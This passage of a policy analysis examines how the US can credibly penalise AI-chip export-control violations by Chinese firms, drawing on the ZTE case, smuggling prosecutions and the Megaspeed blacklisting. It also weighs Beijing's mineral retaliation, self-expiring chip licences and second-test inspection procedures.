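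The lesson about credibility is more mixed. BIS carried out an almost fatal penalty ten weeks after it first asked about the letters, which suggests that officials will act when they have clear evidence and an order ready. But the president then overruled them for a foreign leader. A Chinese firm could reasonably conclude that Washington would impose a severe penalty and then lift it. The firm would still have reason to expect serious losses from a violation, since ZTE lost its leadership and $1.4 billion, including the escrow.

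The threat also failed to deter ZTE, which sent its second false letter four months after accepting the suspended order. Perhaps it thought that nobody would check, or that BIS would never ruin a company over punishments that were never carried out. Either belief would make a penalty of almost any size ineffective.

Beijing still favours appealing to Trump personally. China Money Network describes Xi's relationship with him as possibly China's best tool for containing the technology dispute. Such an appeal harms China less than an embargo would, so even a penalty that draws no retaliation may not last.

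### Prosecutions of chip smugglers

Washington has recently punished many people for diverting AI chips, but mostly in cases unlikely to provoke Beijing. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four of the cases. The sums in these cases are not strictly comparable, because the Tampa figure is for payments and the others are mostly for goods.

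| Case | Sum in the charges | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $510 million | A firm in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent part of them on to China |
| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million | Servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million | A shell company labelled GPUs as "adapter modules" |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.89 million | A company with an estate agent's name shipped 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand |

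Defendants face up to 20 years in prison for export-control violations, though a typical sentence would be shorter. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged eleven people in the four cases and that two have pleaded guilty, so these are mostly still accusations.

Prosecution punishes smugglers severely but does China little harm. The defendants' Chinese customers lose any chips that agents intercept, and perhaps a supplier, but they can look for another. This is partly why Beijing has little reason to retaliate. It also means that prosecutions would have a limited deterrent effect on a government that was happy to let others take the risk.

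The chance of detection seems low too. At a rough price of $30,000 per chip, the $974 million in these four cases would buy about 32,000 H100s, or 5 percent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling up to the end of 2025. If all six investigations together covered $3 billion, the share would be about 15 percent. The comparison is crude because the periods differ and servers contain more than GPUs, but both shares are far below the two-thirds chance of detection that the small penalty requires. Governed chips might raise the chance of detection considerably, because a smuggled chip would have to keep passing its location checks after it left the port.

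### Megaspeed and the response from Beijing

The US government moved slowly up the list of penalties against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

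Commerce blacklisted the company only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the filing cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other entities would divert advanced chips. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) explains that suppliers can expect Washington to refuse most licences for a listed firm, which may also struggle to get American spare parts and software updates. Blacklisting therefore includes several of the milder penalties.

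*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that these were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. The gap lasted until a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive prompted the new listings, and it almost exactly matches the truce that Trump and Xi agreed to at the end of that month. It may have had other causes, but even blacklisting single firms seems to have become politically difficult while Washington was trying to maintain its supply of the minerals.

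Beijing did not visibly retaliate for the listing. The next day it extended the pause in its minerals ban, though nothing shows that the two decisions were connected. This is an easy case because the listed entities are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which gives Beijing less to defend. One possible exception is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, though other reports of the listing do not.

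Beijing also replied mildly when the State Department sanctioned two Chinese firms over Cuba on 5 November 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce protested and reserved the right to respond, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026). Broader measures have drawn stronger replies, including the minerals ban of December 2024, the rare-earth rules of October 2025 and the listing of ten American companies in June 2026.

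A penalty on one or two firms seems fairly safe, at least during a truce, but a penalty on a whole class of firms does not. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is an exception so far, since it affects a whole sector but has drawn only warnings. A firm's size probably matters too. Beijing might treat blacklisting Huawei's largest rival in AI chips, or a leading laboratory, as an attack on the whole sector.

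### Who has to act next

Someone in Washington has to decide to blacklist a firm, and during trade talks any official who fears for the talks has a reason to delay. A usage licence that lapses unless the issuer renews it removes the need for that decision. If a firm fails its check, its chips stop working at the end of the term unless an official decides to help it. Beijing must then choose whether to escalate by withholding minerals, and it may have to explain to other magnet buyers why it widened the dispute.

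China already has a measure of this kind, a minerals ban that returns on 28 January 2027 unless the government extends the pause. The first pause lasted a year and the second lasts two months, so Beijing now decides more often whether to extend it. Zhou Mi, the Ministry of Commerce researcher, told Global Times that the latest extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". When a ban returns by default, a government can present extending the pause as a favour. Washington could present renewing chip licences in the same way.

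ZTE's suspended order was partly protected against a threat of retaliation. The firm had agreed to the penalty in advance, which left less to argue about, but BIS still had to activate it.

Beijing could reject Washington's view of who escalated. An American control would have disabled chips that a Chinese firm had paid for, and the firm's customers would have lost their services the same day. Beijing could call this sabotage and retaliate as if Washington had struck first. Its complaint about the H20 suggests that it would. It could also tell Chinese firms to refuse governed chips altogether, which would prevent tampering but leave Washington without any chips to disable.

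A supplier could reduce the shock by stating the expiry terms in the sale contract, renewing licences automatically for buyers who pass, and warning buyers before the chips stop. These steps would make the sabotage charge less convincing to other countries. They probably wouldn't satisfy Beijing, whose main objection would be to the dependence itself. They also wouldn't stop an American president from renewing a licence as a favour, the way Trump lifted the ban on ZTE. Automatic penalties in the chip make punishment more certain, but they invite the same complaint.

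### Reducing exposure before making threats

The small penalty in the example needs no special preparation, because the enforcing state would impose it even if retaliation were certain. The larger penalties do need preparation, so it makes sense to stockpile magnets before threatening a sector-wide cut-off. If Washington made the threat first, Beijing could restrict magnet exports while stocks were still low.

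But Beijing can retaliate with something other than magnets. Fishman recounts that when China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone manufacturer, the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone. He also lists pharmaceuticals among China's strong chokepoints. Suppose the enforcing state would lose 20 from a magnet embargo and 12 from a battery embargo. Even a complete stockpile of magnets would reduce its loss from retaliation only to 12. The state would then impose the large penalty at any chance of retaliation below 0.75, up from 0.45, but stockpiling more magnets would not raise that threshold further.

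Preparation also takes time, and violations would continue in the meantime. An enforcing state could impose small penalties from the start and threaten larger ones only as it became less exposed to retaliation. This would keep it from bluffing early on, but the target could estimate roughly how long penalties would stay mild.

Joint penalties with allies would hurt the target more if they stopped it from buying from another country, and the allies could share scarce minerals. But more governments would have to agree to the penalties, and Beijing could threaten whichever had the smallest mineral stocks.

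### Procedures for disputed findings

A second test can make the evidence much stronger. In the earlier example, a location check flagged 900 altered chips and 1,980 unaltered ones. Suppose inspectors examine every flagged chip with a different method that has the same error rates. This second test flags 810 of the altered chips and about 40 of the unaltered ones, so roughly 95 percent of the chips flagged twice are altered. The chance of detecting an altered chip falls from 90 to 81 percent, which is still enough for the small penalty to deter.

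The two tests must have different sources of error. Repeating the location check would mostly repeat the same network faults, but opening a sample of the chips in a laboratory would avoid them. The United States and the buyer's government could choose the laboratory before any dispute and set deadlines so that neither could delay the result indefinitely. American officials have already inspected Megaspeed jointly with Singaporean police, but a firm inside China would need its government's permission to cooperate.

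Beijing may prefer to refuse inspection, since an accepted finding would weaken its case for retaliation. Washington could make refusal to present a chip a violation in its own right, with a modest penalty such as loss of the next shipment. Refusal is much easier to prove than tampering. BIS had a similar advantage with ZTE, because it activated the suspended denial order over false statements the company had admitted and didn't have to prove a new illegal sale.
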